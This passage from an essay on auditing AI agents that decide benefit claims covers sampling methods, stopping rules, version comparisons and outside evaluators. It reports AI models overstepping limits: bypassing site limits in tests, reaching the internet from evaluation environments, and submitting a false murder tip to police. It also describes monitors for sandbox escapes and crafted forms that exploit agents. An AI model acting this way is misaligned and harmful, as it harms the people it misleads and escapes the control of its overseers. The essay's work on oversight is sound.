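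Some institutions already use AI for checks of this kind. *Managerial Courts*, by Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, describes AI-based tools that do quality control once left to appeals, including checking default judgments in Los Angeles. Running the Los Angeles tool on the judgments that lawyers have already reviewed carefully would show how many of the known defects it catches.

### Combining many AI reviews with a few human ones

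Prediction-powered inference is a way to use AI reviews without having to trust them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper of that name. An AI reviewer labels every decision, people label a small random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to correct the AI's average. A version from later that year adds a weight, w, for how useful the AI labels are:

estimate = human error rate in sample + w × (AI flag rate for all decisions − AI flag rate in sample)

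Suppose that, in another month, people review a simple random sample of 1,000 decisions and find errors in 5.1 per cent. The AI reviewer flags 9 per cent of the sample but only 8 per cent of all decisions, so the error rate is probably slightly higher in the sample than among all decisions. The original method, which uses a weight of 1, lowers the estimate to 4.1 per cent, while a weight of 0.4 lowers it to 4.7 per cent.

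For the AI reviewer in the earlier example, a weight of 0.4 is close to the best choice. The human reviews alone give a margin of about 1.3 percentage points. A weight of 0.4 narrows it to 1.1, as much as about 330 extra human reviews would. A weight of 1 widens it to 1.5 because the AI's false alarms add more noise than information. An AI reviewer with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.99 would narrow the margin to 0.6 points, as much as 3,300 extra human reviews would.

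The method corrects for the AI's mistakes, including those it shares with the agent, as long as the cases humans review are a random sample. It doesn't correct for mistakes by the human reviewers. If they disagree as often as the judges and the Appeals Council did in 1982, the estimate will be precise, but it will be doubtful what it measures.

### When to stop the agent

The agency should set its stopping rule before it sees any results, because a manager with a backlog can always explain one bad month. Suppose the agency considers a wrongful denial rate of 3 per cent tolerable and stops the agent from denying claims if reviewers find 25 or more wrongful denials among the 500 cases they check that month. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the rule would stop the agent by chance in about one month in 100. If the true rate were 6 per cent, it would stop the agent in about 85 months out of 100.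 The 30 wrongful denials in the earlier example would trigger the rule.

The agency also needs another way to process claims if it stops using the agent. At the state agencies' pace of 276 disability cases a year per worker, replacing the agent with staff would take more than 4,300 people. It is more realistic to return to the previous version of the agent, whose error rate the audit has already measured, and have staff take the claims that version handled badly.

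Some actions should stop the agent the first time they occur, such as opening a system it has no permission to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Another option is to remove a permission. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026.

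### A fresh baseline after each update

When an agent's model is replaced with a new version, the old accuracy rate no longer applies, because the new version may decide cases differently. Changing the agent's instructions or the databases it searches can matter just as much.

Before the switch, the agency can run the new version on last month's 100,000 files and compare it with the old one. Suppose they disagree on 2,000. Either version can only grant or deny, so if each claim has one right answer, exactly one version is right on each of those files. Reviewers read a random 300 without knowing which version gave which answer, and find the old version right on 180 and the new one on 120. The new version therefore makes more errors:

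2,000 × (180 − 120) ÷ 300 = 400 more

The margin of error is about 200, so the error rate has risen by 0.4 percentage points, plus or minus 0.2. Separate random samples of 1,000 files for each version would have had a margin of 1.8 points, too wide to detect the change.

This comparison doesn't reveal the errors both versions make, so the agency still needs a new random core once the new version starts deciding claims, preferably a larger one in the first month. If reviewers found no invented medical findings in 6,000 of the old version's decisions, the agency can't treat that as firm evidence that the new version won't invent any.

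### How long a fault can go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

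Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Detection and reporting together took 81 days, so Anthropic may have found the problem sooner. But an agent deciding 100,000 claims a month would make about 266,000 decisions in 81 days.

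Anthropic took longer to find one of the cybersecurity incidents, which happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. An AI-run search for exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet had picked out about 141,000 records but missed a set of others. Staff found the missing set while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for simple signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. To estimate what such a scan misses, people would have to read a random sample of the records it did not flag.

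In the benefits audit, drawing the random core daily would shorten the delay. With about 33 reviews a day, a fault that affects one decision in 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of being found within nine days, provided the reviewers read the files promptly and recognise the problem.

### Outside evaluators and their access

The veterans' programmes show what can happen when an organisation's own reviewers produce its accuracy rate. AI companies have begun to use outside evaluators, but to assess the safety of their models rather than benefit decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that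 Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

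OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain what limits its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

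The Huntington fraud suggests the critics are right about the list. If Charlie Andrus, the office's chief judge, had drawn up a list of approved contacts for an outside auditor, he would probably have left off the two women who reported the scheme.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the finished model misses risks that arise earlier or depend on a company's procedures. Similarly, an auditor who tests a benefits agent on sample files won't learn whether staff override its grants or ignore its warnings. Auditors of claims should at least be able to read the whole log, choose the sample, talk to staff privately, and publish both error rates. They could do all this without revealing anything about individual claimants.

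### Objections to the comparison

An AI agent has no claim to decisional independence. The agency can order it to change a finding, select its decisions for review because it grants too many claims, or replace it without showing good cause. Most of the legal limits that made judges hard to manage do not apply to agents, which is an advantage over a judge who ignores policy.

But judges' independence also protected claimants. Judges who felt pressure during the Bellmon Review could sue and testify about it. With an agent, a manager could lower the grant rate by adding a line to its instructions, and no one in Carl's position would know. To replace that protection, the agency could publish every change to the agent's instructions, and the auditor could rerun a fixed set of files before and after each one. An unexplained fall in the grant rate on the same files would be much clearer evidence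 of pressure than the judges had.

A second objection is that much of what agents do has no agreed standard. A benefit claim has a statute, regulations and an appeal body, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers or writes a research summary has no equivalent, and two competent people may want quite different things from it. An accuracy rate for such work would mostly measure the reviewers' preferences. Blind second reviews could still show how much reviewers disagree. If reviewers agree barely more often than they would by chance, the organisation should settle its standard before it reports any accuracy rate.

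Auditors can do better by checking whether an agent broke limits that most people accept. People don't need a full theory of good research to agree that an agent should not send police a false murder tip. An audit of open-ended work could count forbidden actions, false statements and ignored instructions, and let the people who use the results judge overall quality. It would miss poor work that has none of these faults.

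The unit of review is also harder to define. A claim ends in one decision, but the runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and involved many actions. A reviewer who reads only the final result could miss a break-in halfway through, while one who reads a random sample of single actions would lack the context to understand them. Sampling whole runs and having people read the riskiest actions in each seems the most workable compromise, though it takes much more effort per case than reading a benefit file.

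Finally, applicants and their representatives can learn to exploit an agent's mistakes. Eric Conn needed a corrupt judge to win claims with his 15 pre-filled forms, but a form that persuades one copy of an agent will probably persuade every copy, and news of its wording could spread within days. Last month's error rate would then be a poor guide to this month's. The search for identical evidence should therefore run every day, across all the claims in the log.
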